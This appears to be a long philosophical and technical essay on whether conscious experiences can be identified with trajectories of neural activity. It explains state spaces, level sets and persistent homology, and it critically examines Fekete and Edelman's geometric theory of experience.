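# Whether experiences can be identified from trajectories of neural activity

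## Brain states, trajectories and what it would mean to identify an experience

Neuroscientists can record many nerve cells at once and track how their activity changes over time. Some theorists hold that the path this activity takes determines what a creature experiences. On their view, seeing red differs from seeing green because brain activity takes a different path in each case, and a person under anaesthesia experiences nothing because the paths then lack some structure that waking paths have. Tomer Fekete and Shimon Edelman's geometric theory, for example, ties the structure of experience to the structure of all the paths a brain's activity could take. If such a theory is right, a mathematical function of the paths could distinguish wakefulness from anaesthesia, and a finer division of the paths could identify particular experiences.

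The terms "state" and "trajectory" come from dynamical systems theory, the mathematics of how systems change over time. "Identifying" an experience can mean telling from a recording of neural activity what a person experiences, or it can mean that the activity *is* the experience. Writers on the subject often switch between the two meanings.

### From states to trajectories

Suppose an experimenter measures the firing rates of three neurons. The three numbers give the state of this small system at that moment, and they are also the coordinates of a point in a space with three axes. The set of all such points, one for each possible combination of firing rates, is the state space. Forty neurons need forty axes, which nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. In *Phenomenology and connectionism*, which relates neural networks to the philosopher Edmund Husserl's descriptions of experience,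 Yoshimi (2011) explains that thinking spatially is useful in part because the distance between two points measures how alike the two states are.

Real recordings capture far less than the whole brain, so the state space in any study represents only what the investigators chose to measure. The primer *From Signals to Trajectories* (2026) covers EEG and MEG, which pick up the brain's electric and magnetic fields from outside the skull. Analysts commonly combine the signals from all the sensors into a few principal components (the directions along which the signals vary most) and use those as the axes. This loses less information than one might expect, because brain activity tends to occupy a small part of the available space. The review *The geometry of cognition* (2026) describes the same tendency in recordings from populations of neurons.

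As activity changes, the point moves, and the path it takes is a trajectory. Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016), in *System, Subsystem, Hive*, define a trajectory as a sequence of states ordered in time. Here is an invented one, for three units at four moments:

| | Moment 1 | Moment 2 | Moment 3 | Moment 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit A | 2 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Unit B | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Unit C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

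Each column is a state, a point in three dimensions. Writing the columns one after another gives twelve numbers, (2, 0, 1, 4, 1, 1, 5, 3, 0, 3, 4, 0), which are the coordinates of one point in a space with twelve axes. That point represents the whole path. In general, *N* units at *M* moments give *N* × *M* coordinates, so a hundred units sampled every millisecond for half a second give 50,000.

A point in the larger space depends on the order of the states. If the same four states occur in reverse, the list becomes (3, 4, 0, 5, 3, 0, 4, 1, 1, 2, 0, 1), which is a different point, about 6.9 units from the original by the ordinary distance formula. An analyst who pooled the states and ignored their order would find no difference between the two sequences.

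Most points in the twelve-dimensional space represent activity the system will never produce. Yoshimi illustrates this with a simulated network of two neurons. One could draw any curve in its two-dimensional state space, but the connections between the neurons allow only curves that spiral towards one resting point. When simulated objects pass by and stimulate the network at regular intervals, the curves are loops instead, which are also a tiny fraction of the conceivable curves. Fekete and colleagues likewise count only the trajectories a system can produce under its normal conditions, which include the limits on how strongly each element can respond and the range of inputs the system can receive. The trajectory space is the set of all such trajectories of a given duration.

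A recording can only sample the trajectory space. An hour of data cut into half-second pieces yields 7,200 trajectories, from which the experimenter has to infer the shape of the whole space. The space also depends on the system's condition. Moyal, Fekete and Edelman (2019), in *Dynamical Emergence Theory (DET)*, define it relative to a "dynamical regime", so the same brain can have different trajectory spaces when awake and under anaesthesia.

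### Functions and level sets

Here, a function is a rule that gives every point in a space one number. Height above sea level, for example, is a function on the points of a map. A level set is the set of all points where a function has a given value, such as all the points on the map at 300 metres, which are marked by a contour line. Points in the same level set need not be near each other. If the map shows two separate hills, the 300-metre level set may be two closed loops with a valley between them.

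A level set of trajectories is the set of all trajectories with the same score, just as a level set on a map is the set of all positions with the same height. It usually has one dimension fewer than the space it lies in, so it is usually a line on a two-dimensional map and an eleven-dimensional surface in a twelve-dimensional space.

Whether two trajectories count as the same depends on the function used to classify them. In the example above, the sum of all twelve numbers is 24 for both the trajectory and its reversal, so that function puts them in one level set. The total activity at the last moment minus the total at the first is 4 for the trajectory and −4 for its reversal, so that function separates them. Both functions are valid, but they discard different information. Sorting states of consciousness requires a classifying function that ignores the many differences among waking trajectories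 but still separates them from anaesthetised ones. Fekete's candidate is the state indicator function, which, as Moyal and colleagues describe it, scores trajectories by their complexity. Each state of consciousness gets its own level set, and Fekete studies the shape of that set using persistent homology, a method of counting pieces, loops and cavities.

### States of consciousness and contents

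*Neural activity patterns stabilize during wakefulness and conscious experience* (van Gaal, 2025) separates an organism's global state of consciousness, such as being awake, asleep or in a coma, from conscious content, which is whatever the organism is aware of. A woman who looks up from her newspaper to listen to the rain changes the content of her experience but stays in the same state. A function that classifies states needs only a handful of values, while one that classifies contents needs a distinct value for every shade, smell and twinge of pain.

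The line between the two is less clear than the definitions suggest. People woken from non-REM sleep, long regarded as an unconscious state, often report dreams. *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking* considers the reverse possibility, that someone wide awake may briefly be conscious of nothing in particular. So a function can correctly label a recording "asleep" without showing whether the sleeper was experiencing anything.

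Researchers also disagree about whether states of consciousness fall on a single scale. According to *Methodological issues in consciousness research*, the evidence does not tie coma, sleep and wakefulness to any one neural mechanism, and critics have questioned the idea of "levels". This matters for a function like Fekete's, because a single number puts states in order even if they have no order of their own. *Modelling developments in consciousness within a multidimensional framework* sets out McKilliam's alternative, which treats a global state as the set of capacities a creature has available at the time, such as the capacity for colour experience. Because this view concerns what *could* happen, it is fairly compatible with the notion of a trajectory space, but it gives no reason to expect one score to capture the set.

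### A function from brain states to experiences

Yoshimi gives the proposal its most general form. He posits a space *B* of possible brain states and a space *C* of possible conscious states, where a conscious state is everything a person is aware of at a moment. A function *f* maps each brain state *x* in *B′*, a part of *B*, to *f*(*x*), the conscious state of anyone in that brain state. *B′* excludes brain states in a coma or dreamless sleep because they have no corresponding conscious state.

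The philosophical assumption behind *f* is supervenience, which means that two people cannot differ in their experience without differing in their brain states. This still allows people with different brain states to have the same experience. Yoshimi thinks many brain states probably correspond to one conscious state, since a single neuron can alter its firing slightly, or die, without any apparent change in experience. He cites work from the 1960s in which Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that people reported a sensation only when electrical stimulation of the cortex passed a threshold. The argument relies on what people report, so someone who believes that each experience corresponds to exactly one brain state could reply that weaker stimulation did change the experience, but too little for anyone to notice.

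If *f* is many-to-one, it sorts *B′* into classes, each containing all the brain states that yield one experience. Each class is in effect a level set of *f*, with an experience as the value instead of a number. Identifying an experience from brain activity would mean finding its class. Yoshimi acknowledges that nobody knows what *f* is. Little is known about the structure of *C* either. In one case he raises, four tones can be so close in pitch that each sounds the same as the next, while the first and last sound different. If tones that a listener cannot tell apart produce the same experience, brain states cannot be divided cleanly into classes. Yoshimi leaves open whether the problem lies in experience itself or only in people's judgements about it.

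As a waking brain moves through *B′*, *f* assigns a conscious state to each point it visits, and these states form a path through *C*, which is a stream of consciousness. The brain's wiring and surroundings limit the paths it can take through *B′*, and therefore the streams of consciousness it can have. A path in *B′* can look quite different from the corresponding path in *C*. For example, an oscillation in *B′* might correspond to a single unchanging point in *C*.

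Yoshimi assumes that the state of the brain at an instant settles what the person experiences at that instant, whereas Fekete and Edelman think experience takes time and treat the trajectory as the basic unit. To fit their view, *f* has to take whole trajectories as inputs. In the invented example, a brain that ran the four states backwards would, on Yoshimi's assumption, have the same momentary experiences in the opposite order. If *f* applies to trajectories instead, the reversed trajectory is a different input, and the corresponding experience might have nothing in common with the original.

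### Prediction, correspondence and identity

Theorists use brain states and trajectories to make three claims, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another. Moyal and colleagues make all three in *Dynamical Emergence Theory*. First, they hold that anyone can test a proposed mapping from activity to experience, even someone who defines awareness purely by behaviour. Second, they hold that the contents of consciousness are "isomorphic" to the brain's macrostates (groups of detailed states that the brain's own dynamics keep together), meaning that the two share the same structure. Third, they write that experience "is the system's trajectory through its set of macrostates".

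**Prediction** is the claim that a function of brain activity can be used to forecast what people will report. Anaesthetists already use such a function in the bispectral index monitor, which converts a patient's EEG into a number from 0 to 100. Values from 40 to 60 are supposed to mean that the patient is adequately anaesthetised. Fekete and colleagues class it as data fitting without a theory, and the manufacturers do not disclose the details. To support a claim of prediction, the function must succeed on new recordings from people whose data were not used to choose it. This is hard to test under anaesthesia, because patients cannot be questioned at the time and a report given after waking concerns an earlier time.

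A function can predict well for the wrong reason. *Noradrenergic activity as a key target in modulating consciousness* cites an earlier finding by the same researchers that the sedative propofol altered both conscious and unconscious processing. A function that separates sedated from alert recordings might therefore respond to changes unrelated to experience.

**Correspondence** is the claim that a law links neural activity to experience, including in cases nobody has recorded. Yoshimi's supervenience requires only that the same brain state always come with the same experience. Fekete and colleagues make a much stronger claim, that every salient feature of experience matches some feature of the trajectory space, and vice versa. On their theory, similar experiences go with trajectories that lie close together. Support for correspondence would have to include a measure of experience that is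 independent of the neural data, such as people's judgements of how alike a range of colours look, and the two would have to agree across the range. Interventions would also help, since changing the structure of the activity should change the experience to match. Two different experiences with the same trajectory would refute both versions of the claim.

It is also hard to say how much of the brain the law has to mention. Activity that reliably accompanies seeing a face may not be enough to produce the experience of a face. *A mechanistic alternative to minimal sufficiency as the guiding principle* raises this objection to the usual description of neural correlates as "sufficient" for consciousness. It notes that on several theories, the activity that codes for a content becomes conscious only with the help of processes that code for no particular content. So a correspondence between an experience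 and activity in one brain area may hold only while the rest of the brain supplies those processes.

**Identity** is the claim that neural activity, under the right description, is the experience. Moyal and colleagues make this claim in the sentence about macrostates. According to Closer To Truth's summary, *O'Reilly-Shah's State Space Theory and Computational Dynamic Monism*, O'Reilly-Shah makes another version of the claim, equating consciousness with a computational process extended in time. This is supposed to dissolve the question of why such a process should feel like anything.

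If an experience is a trajectory, then two different trajectories are two different experiences. Anybody who accepts Yoshimi's point about the single neuron must therefore describe the activity coarsely enough to ignore trivial differences, as Moyal and colleagues do with macrostates. An analyst can always find some grouping of this kind, but an experience cannot depend on how an analyst groups the data. An anaesthetist may use whatever sensors and time steps give accurate forecasts, but a defender of identity has to show that the chosen description is intrinsic, meaning that it belongs to the brain regardless of what anyone measures.

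Yoshimi's function *f* is compatible with dualism, on which it links physical states to non-physical ones by a law of nature, and with identity theory, on which it links each brain state to itself. A dualist and an identity theorist could agree on every value of *f* and every prediction drawn from it, so better recordings alone would not settle which view is right. The case for identity needs an argument in addition to the correspondence, perhaps that one thing is simpler than two that always occur together, or that the structure of the activity leaves nothing about the experience unexplained.

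## The case that experience lies in the structure of possible activity

Fekete and Edelman built the geometric theory around the requirement that the description of neural activity be intrinsic. They argue that a snapshot of the brain cannot meet this requirement, but that trajectories can, provided the theorist considers all the trajectories a brain could produce as well as the one it is producing now.

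### Conditions on a theory of experience

Fekete and Edelman (2011), in *Towards a computational theory of experience*, start from a problem for computational theories, which explain experience by the pattern of a system's changes, whatever the system is made of. One physical system can fit several patterns. For example, a circuit's output voltage might be high only when both of its input voltages are high. This circuit computes AND if "high" means true, and OR if "high" means false. An engineer can pick whichever reading is useful, but Fekete and Edelman ask why, if experience depends on computation, a system that fits many computational models equally well does not have many different experiences at once.

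They conclude that a theory's explanation of qualia (the felt characters of experiences, such as the redness of red) must be necessary as well as sufficient. Above all, it must be intrinsic, meaning that the activity is the experience it is without anyone having to interpret it. They write that "activity must impose structure on experience intrinsically, or not at all." Edelman and Fekete (2013), in *I am what I am*, illustrate this with an example from integrated information theory. A camera sensor has a million photodiodes, each either on or off. To a photographer, it has 2 to the power of 1,000,000 possible states, one for every picture it could take. But the photodiodes do not affect one another, so in itself the sensor is a million separate things with two states each, and the picture exists only for someone who looks at all of them together.

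Fekete and colleagues add that a theory should assume as little as possible about what experiences are like, and that it should allow experience to come in degrees, because its richness varies over time and anaesthesia can abolish it. They want a measure that applies to any physical system, so that there is a principled way to decide whether slugs are conscious. In a 2012 online discussion, Edelman listed computability as another constraint. A theory must also explain why an experience belongs to the whole brain and not to each of its overlapping parts.

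Integrated information theorists also insist that experience is intrinsic, as do Moyal and Edelman (2019), whose *Dynamical emergence of phenomenal consciousness* outlines a successor to the geometric theory. The condition that experience comes in degrees is easier to dispute, since critics doubt that states of consciousness fall on one scale.

### The argument against momentary activity

Many theories of the mind represent a mental state as a vector, a list of how active each neuron or other unit is at one instant. Fekete and Edelman raise two objections to theories that use only such vectors.

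One problem with such theories is that they rely on inactive units to shape present experience. Suppose a much simplified brain has three colour units, and their state is (5, 0, 0) when someone sees red. The zeros matter because they distinguish this state from (5, 5, 0), which might go with yellow. Yet it is odd that units doing nothing should contribute to what someone feels now. An observer with a list of the units can see that two are inactive, but it is less clear how their inactivity could affect anything within the brain at that instant.

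I think this objection is weaker than it looks.

Inactivity can have physical effects, since when a neuron that inhibits another stops firing, the other becomes more active. But that effect takes time, so a defender of momentary vectors cannot appeal to it. A neuron is also inactive only relative to what the experimenter measures, because one that fires no spikes still has a voltage across its membrane. Fekete and colleagues themselves suspect that graded electrochemical activity contributes more to representation in the brain than spiking does, and at that level few units are ever inactive. Trajectories can also contain zeros, and a unit that stays silent for a whole half-second adds a run of them. Some theorists, such as Balduzzi and Tononi (2009) in *Inactive versus inactivated elements*, accept that silent units count and distinguish a unit that is silent from one that is disabled.

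The other objection is that momentary vectors imply a homogeneous space with no intrinsic structure. If each of the three colour units can take any value from 0 to 5 independently, the possible states fill a solid cube. Nothing in the cube marks where the reds end and the oranges begin, so an outside observer has to draw the line.

This reasoning works only if every combination of activity is possible, and in a real network most are not. In Yoshimi's two-neuron simulation, regular stimulation confined the activity to loops with empty middles. A theorist could therefore still identify experiences with momentary states, and take the structure of experience from the set of states the brain can reach. Fekete and Edelman could reply that the limits on reachable states come from the brain's dynamics, which cannot be recovered from any single vector, so this theorist is no longer using vectors alone.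 That seems right, and it is a reason to include the dynamics in the theory, but it does not establish that an experience is a trajectory.

Trajectories carry information that a set of states lacks. Suppose measured activity repeatedly traces a figure of eight. (It can cross itself because inputs and unmeasured variables also affect where it goes next.) The set of states has two loops, which meet at the crossing. The activity passes through the crossing in two different directions, so the short trajectories there differ even though the state is the same. The space of short trajectories is therefore a single loop. The structure of the activity depends on whether its points are states or trajectories, and a theorist needs a reason to prefer one.

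Edelman and Fekete's reason is that trajectories need no outside interpreter. They write that a dynamical system is its own interpreter, because it computes its future from its past and from whatever influences it. This takes time, so experience must be a process and not a state. They quote the cognitive scientist Michael Spivey, who tells readers "You are the trajectory," not a ball rolling through state space or a passenger on the ball. But a pendulum's future also follows from its past and from outside influences. Being one's own interpreter in this sense might be necessary for experience, but it cannot distinguish brains from pendulums, so the difference must lie in the structure of the trajectory space.

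Edelman gave a further reason in the 2012 discussion. He called the total state of a distributed system a fiction that exists only for an external observer, because communication between its parts is never instantaneous. No neuron can respond to what all the others are doing at that moment. This means the brain cannot use its total state at an instant, but not that it has no such state. The argument also counts against trajectories, since they are sequences of instantaneous states. Perhaps the best answer is that the parts do influence one another over half a second, so a whole trajectory describes something they do jointly even if no single moment of it does.

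### A quale as a place in a domain

Fekete and colleagues base their positive theory on the claim that even the simplest quale is related to others. A particular red is closer to orange than to green, and it belongs to the category red, which is linked to many other categories. They infer that a quale can exist only as part of a domain of possible experiences. On this view, a creature capable of just one colour experience would not be seeing red. An earlier conference poster, *The representational capacity of cortical tissue* (2007), proposes a related idea, that the distinctions a cognitive system can make limit the kinds of activity space that could hold them.

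The inference is open to question. Someone 180 centimetres tall is closer in height to a person of 175 than to a person of 150, but would still be 180 centimetres tall if nobody else existed. Red might also resemble orange because of what red is like on its own. To rule this out, the geometric theory needs the further claim that only its relations to other possible activity make a piece of activity an experience of red. Critics who think that experiences have qualities beyond their relations will reject this claim, though the invented colour units give it some appeal, since nothing about the numbers (5, 0, 0) is red. If the critics are right, the theory loses its reason for bringing in the whole domain.

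In the theory, similar experiences have trajectories that lie close together, so the trajectories form clusters, and each cluster is a category. Scarlets and crimsons might form separate clusters on a fine scale, but on a coarser scale they merge into a cluster of reds, which merges into a cluster of colours. Members of a category need not share a defining feature, because each only has to resemble its neighbours, as members of a family do.

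Which experiences count as alike depends on how the distance between trajectories is measured. Suppose one unit is recorded at four moments and has a pulse of activity at the second, giving the trajectory (0, 5, 0, 0). If the pulse comes one moment later, the trajectory is (0, 0, 5, 0). The Euclidean distance between these two is about 7.1, while the original is only 5 from no activity at all, (0, 0, 0, 0). By this measure, a slight delay would change the experience more than removing the activity altogether, which is hard to believe. A better formula could allow for small shifts in time, but the theorist would then need to show that the brain's own dynamics justify it, because otherwise an observer's choice would determine which experiences are alike.

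Fekete and colleagues also hold that for any experience there is another that differs from it infinitesimally, and that one could gradually change any experience into a completely different one. This is compatible with the clusters if they are dense regions with sparser ones between them, or if a path can go around the gaps. Otherwise, a gradual change from seeing red to smelling coffee would have to cross an empty gap.

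A person's state of consciousness affects the whole arrangement of clusters. Without consciousness there should be no clusters, and as experience becomes richer, finer distinctions become possible and the clusters multiply. Fekete and colleagues hold that the richness of experience is constant within one state of consciousness. This makes more sense if richness belongs to the range of experiences open to the person, which is the same in front of a blank wall as at a carnival, even though the carnival looks richer to someone equally awake for both.

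The theory's central assumption is that the trajectory space is isomorphic to the domain of experience. Fekete and colleagues defend this two-way match by asking what would explain why some structural features of the space had counterparts in experience and others did not. A sceptic could answer with Yoshimi's point that a single neuron's firing can change slightly without any apparent change in experience. The claim covers only "salient" features, which may exclude such cases. But without a rule for deciding which features are salient, a defender could dismiss any mismatch as not salient.

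The isomorphism does not require that experiences match the world. Fekete and colleagues note that any experience that seems to come from an external stimulus could in principle be a dream or a hallucination, so similar trajectories can have different causes. A hallucinated tomato would look the same as a real one if the neural trajectories were the same.

### Why the space needs holes

If categories are clusters in the trajectory space, and no outside observer may draw their boundaries, the space itself must contain those boundaries. Fekete and colleagues consider a homogeneous solid cube of any number of dimensions. One can cut it in half or into a thousand smaller cubes, but nothing about the cube favours one division over another. They conclude that a space with intrinsic structure must have holes. They compare this to drawing in one colour of ink, which is possible only if some of the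 page is left blank.

Holes can have different dimensions. A circle has one one-dimensional hole, the surface of a sphere encloses one two-dimensional hole, and the surface of a doughnut has two one-dimensional holes and one two-dimensional hole. The theory uses the number and dimension of the holes at every scale as a guide to how complex the clusters are.

The cube example shows that a uniform solid has no natural divisions, but not that only holes can supply them. A dumbbell has no holes in the mathematical sense, yet it has two obvious parts joined by a narrow neck. Divisions can also come from frequency. Suppose a brain could produce every trajectory in a solid region but produced some thousands of times more often than others. The frequent ones would form clusters even though no trajectory was missing. A theorist could turn the rare regions into holes by ignoring trajectories below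 some frequency, but would then have to justify the cut-off or examine the space at every cut-off. It is safer to conclude that structure requires some departure from uniformity, such as holes.

Colour illustrates the difficulty. Standard models arrange colours in a solid without holes, with hue varying around a central axis of greys and lightness increasing from bottom to top. If the trajectory space for colour had the same shape, the cube argument would seem to imply that colours have no intrinsic categories. Fekete and colleagues could reply that the colour solid may not be uniform, because people distinguish shades more finely in some parts of it than in others, though this would concede that something other than holes can provide structure. They could also reply that the colour solid may be the wrong object to consider, because nobody experiences a colour apart from a place, a shape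 and much else, and the space of whole experiences might have holes that a space of colours lacks.

### Why experience would need continuous time

In *The (lack of) mental life of some machines* (2012), Fekete and Edelman conclude that if any machine can have experiences, it must be a "time-continuous" analog system open to outside influences, and so entirely different from a digital computer. A digital computation moves in steps between states from a fixed, finite list, while quantities such as voltage vary smoothly in an analog system.

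The argument, as Fekete and colleagues later summarise it, begins from the premise that experience seems to unfold without gaps. If experience shares its structure with the activity that realises it, that activity must unfold without gaps too.

A system's activity can be continuous in its values or in time. Suppose three units can each take one of ten values at each of four moments. They have at most a trillion trajectories, each separated from its nearest neighbours by a gap. The geometric theory requires every experience to have others infinitesimally different from it, which these gaps rule out. The gaps would disappear if the values varied smoothly, even if time still advanced in steps. To show that time must also be continuous, Fekete and Edelman need the premise that each experience flows without breaks.

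Some theorists do not accept that premise. They hold that perception is discrete, a series of separate moments like the frames of a film, even when it seems continuous. *Time Slices* (Herzog, Kammer and Scharnowski, 2016) gives the example of watching a diver leap from a cliff, where the viewer seems to see the diver at every moment of the fall. According to the review *Consciousness Without Content*, discrete theorists generally think that the brain integrates information unconsciously, for perhaps 100 to 500 milliseconds, and that the result then becomes conscious all at once.

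Doerig, Scharnowski and Herzog (2019), in *Building perception block by block*, defend such a two-stage model against criticism from Fekete and others. One of their examples is apparent motion, in which two lights flash one after the other in different places and people see a single light move between them. The brain has no information about the direction of movement until the second flash, yet people seem to see the light moving before it reaches the second place. The two-stage model can explain this because the percept forms only after both flashes. Doerig and colleagues argue that a simple sliding window, in which experience at each instant draws on a short stretch of recent input, cannot explain the effect.

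Defenders of continuity reply that the evidence for discrete perception fits continuous models as well. *Consciousness Without Content* also reports the complaint that researchers sometimes confuse how long a stimulus must last for someone to perceive it with how long the experience lasts. Edelman and Fekete claim in a conference abstract that experience must extend over time "if only because coordination requires time," but coordination could take time to produce an experience that does not itself extend over time, just as a photograph may need a long exposure and still show everything at once. They would have to answer that the coordinated activity is the experience rather than something that produces it.

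*Modelling Consciousness within Mental Monism* argues that no observation could reveal continuous experience, because people have had only finitely many experiences and a continuum has infinitely many points. But this argument does not favour discrete perception, because a person who notices no gaps might be having a continuous experience or might be unable to notice gaps.

The dispute matters more to the geometric theory than to its rivals. On the two-stage model, brain activity is continuous but experience is not, so the isomorphism between them fails in at least one respect. Fekete and colleagues could retreat to the weaker claim that one trajectory of fixed duration, say half a second, corresponds to one experience, and say nothing about what happens within that time. They would keep the clusters and the holes but lose this argument for excluding digital computers.

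### Trajectories that are not occurring

Fekete and Edelman's theory faces a problem similar to one they raise against identifying experiences with momentary vectors of neural activity. They object that, on the vector view, inactive units help shape present experience. But on their own theory, a woman looking at a tomato sees red partly because her brain could have followed other trajectories, such as those for green. This is arguably harder to accept, since inactive neurons at least exist in her brain, while the other trajectories are not occurring at all.

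Their best reply is that the possible trajectories describe something present. A spring on a table has a certain stiffness even when nobody is stretching it, because of how its metal is arranged now. Similarly, the connections between a brain's neurons and the limits on their responses determine what the brain could do. Fekete and colleagues treat a system's equations and its trajectory space as equivalent descriptions of the same dynamics. If so, the objection to momentary vectors is that they leave out the dynamics that give unrealised possibilities a basis in the brain, not that those possibilities are irrelevant.

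Whether a system carries out a computation also depends on what it could do. Fekete and colleagues discuss a thought experiment in which people who know no Chinese each act as one unit in a network that converses in Chinese. They deny that the group implements the network, because nothing ensures that each person would respond as the rules require in every normal situation. By this standard, the group could hold a flawless conversation without implementing the network, if its members might have broken the rules in another normal situation.

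One objection to this reply is that it implies experience may differ even when neural activity does not. Suppose a device in the woman's brain would block every trajectory for green, but she keeps looking at the tomato, so the device never acts. Her activity is exactly what it would have been without the device, but her trajectory space is different, so the theory implies that her experience of red may be different too. She would not report any change, because the activity that controls her speech is the same. When asked which cells contribute to experience, Edelman answered that cutting out part of a brain changes how the rest works, and with it the experience. That is plausible when removing a part alters what the remaining neurons do, but the device does not alter what her neurons do.

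Fekete and colleagues can narrow the problem by distinguishing a state of consciousness from its contents. They hold that the complexity of the current trajectory differs between states of consciousness, so whether the woman is conscious could depend on her brain's actual activity. Only what she experiences would depend on her other possible trajectories. They also expect the complexity of individual trajectories to rise and fall with that of the whole space, but the blocking device removes part of the space without changing the current trajectory, so the two need not vary together. To keep the isomorphism, they would have to accept that an experience can change while everything the brain is doing stays the same.

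## How a classifying function and its level sets are built, and what they showed in primate visual cortex

The geometric theory implies that as a brain loses consciousness, its individual trajectories become simpler, and so does the space they belong to. Before he and Edelman published the theory, Fekete and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute and the Hebrew University devised a way to measure both changes and applied it to recordings from the visual cortex of primates. His hypothesis then concerned arousal and the capacity to represent things, not experience.

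In outline, the procedure has six steps:

1. Record neural activity in known conditions, such as anaesthesia, and label each trajectory with its condition.
2. Calculate several measures of complexity for every trajectory.
3. Combine the measures into one score, the state indicator function, that separates the labels.
4. Work out the typical score for each state, and collect trajectories whose scores lie within a small margin of it. These approximate a level set.
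5. Compute the persistent homology of each level set.
6. Compare the resulting Betti numbers (the counts of pieces, loops and cavities) across states.

### From recordings to a score

In *Arousal increases the representational capacity of cortical tissue* (2009), Fekete, Pitowsky and colleagues used voltage-sensitive dye imaging, in which experimenters stain the exposed surface of the brain with a dye whose fluorescence varies with the voltage across cell membranes, and film it. The films capture graded changes in voltage as well as the effects of spikes, which suits a theorist who suspects that graded activity matters more than spikes. Each trajectory was a one-second film.

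One second was a compromise. EEG studies can detect signs of arousal at that timescale, and longer movies would have meant fewer points, since ten minutes of recording yields 600 one-second movies but only 120 five-second ones. This is a sensible way to choose a duration for classifying recordings, but the duration is not intrinsic to the brain.

The measures concerned properties such as how random the activity was, how regularly it was spread over space and time, and how strongly it was correlated. An invented example with two measures, each running from 0 to 1, shows how they can produce a score:

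| Condition | Average correlation | Average regularity | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anaesthesia | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Covered eyes | 0.4 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Visual stimulation | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.7 |

The score here is the correlation plus twice the regularity. Moyal and colleagues describe Fekete's function as a linear combination of this kind, in which more complex trajectories score higher. Movies with different correlations and regularities can get the same score. One with a correlation of 0.6 and a regularity of 0.2 also scores 1.0, so the function classifies it as typical of the covered-eyes condition.

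Fekete and colleagues kept every measure that differed significantly between any two conditions. Fewer would have been enough to classify every movie correctly, but they wanted to preserve all the information about state that they could detect. This rule also includes some measures by chance. Three conditions make three pairs, so at the usual 5 per cent threshold, without any correction, a measure unrelated to arousal has more than a 10 per cent chance of being included.

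The rule also allowed measures that may have little to do with complexity. One was the distribution of the signal's energy across spatial and temporal frequencies. Fekete and colleagues thought it probably did reflect complexity, because some patterns are better than others at driving the neurons that receive them, but they conceded that they could not claim this without a detailed analysis of the anatomy. Including such a measure is not a problem for classifying recordings. But the theory needs the trajectories in a level set to be equally complex, and with such a measure included, trajectories with the same score may not be.

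The construction also used smooth functions to impose inequalities. A smooth step approximates a rule such as "correlation above 0.3" by rising gradually from 0 to 1 around that value, while a smooth bump approximates "correlation between 0.3 and 0.5". Because these functions are smooth, a slight change to a movie changes its score only slightly, so an analyst can adjust the movie little by little until it reaches a chosen score.

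### Two functions that agree on the data

Fekete and colleagues defined a state's typical score as the mean score of the movies recorded in that state. The level set for that score contains every possible movie with the same score, and nobody has recorded most of them. Its shape therefore depends on how the function behaves where there are no data.

In another invented example, this time in two dimensions, trajectories from one state cluster around (0, 0), while those from another form two clusters, around (2, 0) and (−2, 0). The functions *x*² and *x*² + *y*² are both near 0 for the first state and near 4 for the second. Both separate the states perfectly, and nothing in the recordings favors one over the other.

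Yet the two functions have very different level sets at 4. The level set of *x*² is a pair of vertical lines, one through each cluster, so it has two pieces and no loops. The level set of *x*² + *y*² is a circle of radius 2, which has one piece and one loop. An analyst who happened to choose *x*² + *y*² might report that the second state has a richer structure than the first, whose level set under that function is a single point, even though the loop comes from the formula and not from the brain.

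The obvious remedy is to use only the parts of the level set that lie close to recorded trajectories. Near (2, 0) and (−2, 0), the line and the circle almost coincide, so both functions now yield two small pieces and no loop. The 2007 poster *The representational capacity of cortical tissue* did this by calculating level sets only within a small distance ε of the measurements.

The drawback is that the result depends on which trajectories were recorded. Suppose the animal can also produce trajectories around (0, 2) and (0, −2) in the second state, but did not during the session. The restricted level set would have two pieces, whereas a longer recording might have revealed a ring of four clusters. More data would also help to choose between the functions, because *x*² would give the new clusters a score of 0 and wrongly assign them to the first state, while *x*² + *y*² would give them a score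 of 4.

The margin around the typical score raises a similar difficulty. If an analyst uses only recorded movies, a very narrow margin includes very few of them. When scores follow a bell curve, only about eight movies in a thousand lie within 0.01 standard deviations of the mean. Widening the margin to half a standard deviation includes 38 per cent of the movies, but the collection is then only loosely a level set.

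Fekete and colleagues dealt with this by calculating new points. They started from the recorded movies and found points whose scores were 0.01 standard deviations from the typical value, then started another sweep from those points, and so on. This gives many points with almost the same score. But the points are artificial movies that the brain may not be able to produce, even though they have the right score, and the trajectory space is supposed to contain only what the brain can do. Repeated sweeps could also carry the points along the level set and away from the recordings, which in the invented example would bring back the difference between the lines and the circle. A strict limit like the poster's ε prevents this drift, provided the limit is small compared with the gaps between clusters.

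Since every movie already has a label, an analyst could do without the function and directly compare the homology of all the anaesthetised movies with that of all the covered-eyes movies. One reason to use the function is that arousal can vary within a condition. A monkey with its eyes covered may be alert one minute and drowsy the next, and a level set leaves out the atypical movies. But this only helps if the score tracks arousal within a condition, and fitting it to labels for whole conditions does not establish that. The result would be more convincing if the direct comparison put the states in the same order.

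### Counting pieces, loops and cavities

A finite set of points has no loops, because there are only gaps between the points. Persistent homology gets around this by linking points that are close together and seeing what shape results. Take the four corners of a square whose sides have length 1. Link any two corners no further apart than some threshold, and whenever three corners are all linked to one another, fill in the triangle between them. As the threshold grows, the Betti numbers change:

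| Threshold | Links | Pieces (b0) | Loops (b1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | None | 4 | 0 |
| From 1 to just below √2 | The four sides | 1 | 1 |
| √2 (about 1.41) or more | The four sides and both diagonals | 1 | 0 |

At a threshold of 1 the sides form a loop with nothing inside it. The diagonals have length √2, so at that threshold every three corners are linked, the triangles fill the square and the loop vanishes. It has lasted for about 0.41 units of threshold. (Strictly, the four triangles form a closed shell, like the faces of a pyramid with a triangular base. The standard method fills in any four points that are all linked as well, so no cavity appears.)

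How long a feature lasts is some evidence of whether it is real. Four points are weak evidence of a ring. If twelve points were evenly spaced around the circle through the same corners, the loop would appear at a threshold of about 0.37 and last until about 1.22, a range roughly twice as wide as with four points. Randomly scattered points also form loops at some thresholds, but these tend to disappear quickly.

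Fekete and colleagues compare this to reducing the resolution of a photograph of a face. The pores in the skin disappear first, then the nostrils, and in the end only a blob remains. They also point out that ordinary homology ignores size, so a shirt with a hole made by a needle is equivalent to one with a hole made by a spear. Persistence restores some information about size, because a wide hole needs a larger threshold to fill it.

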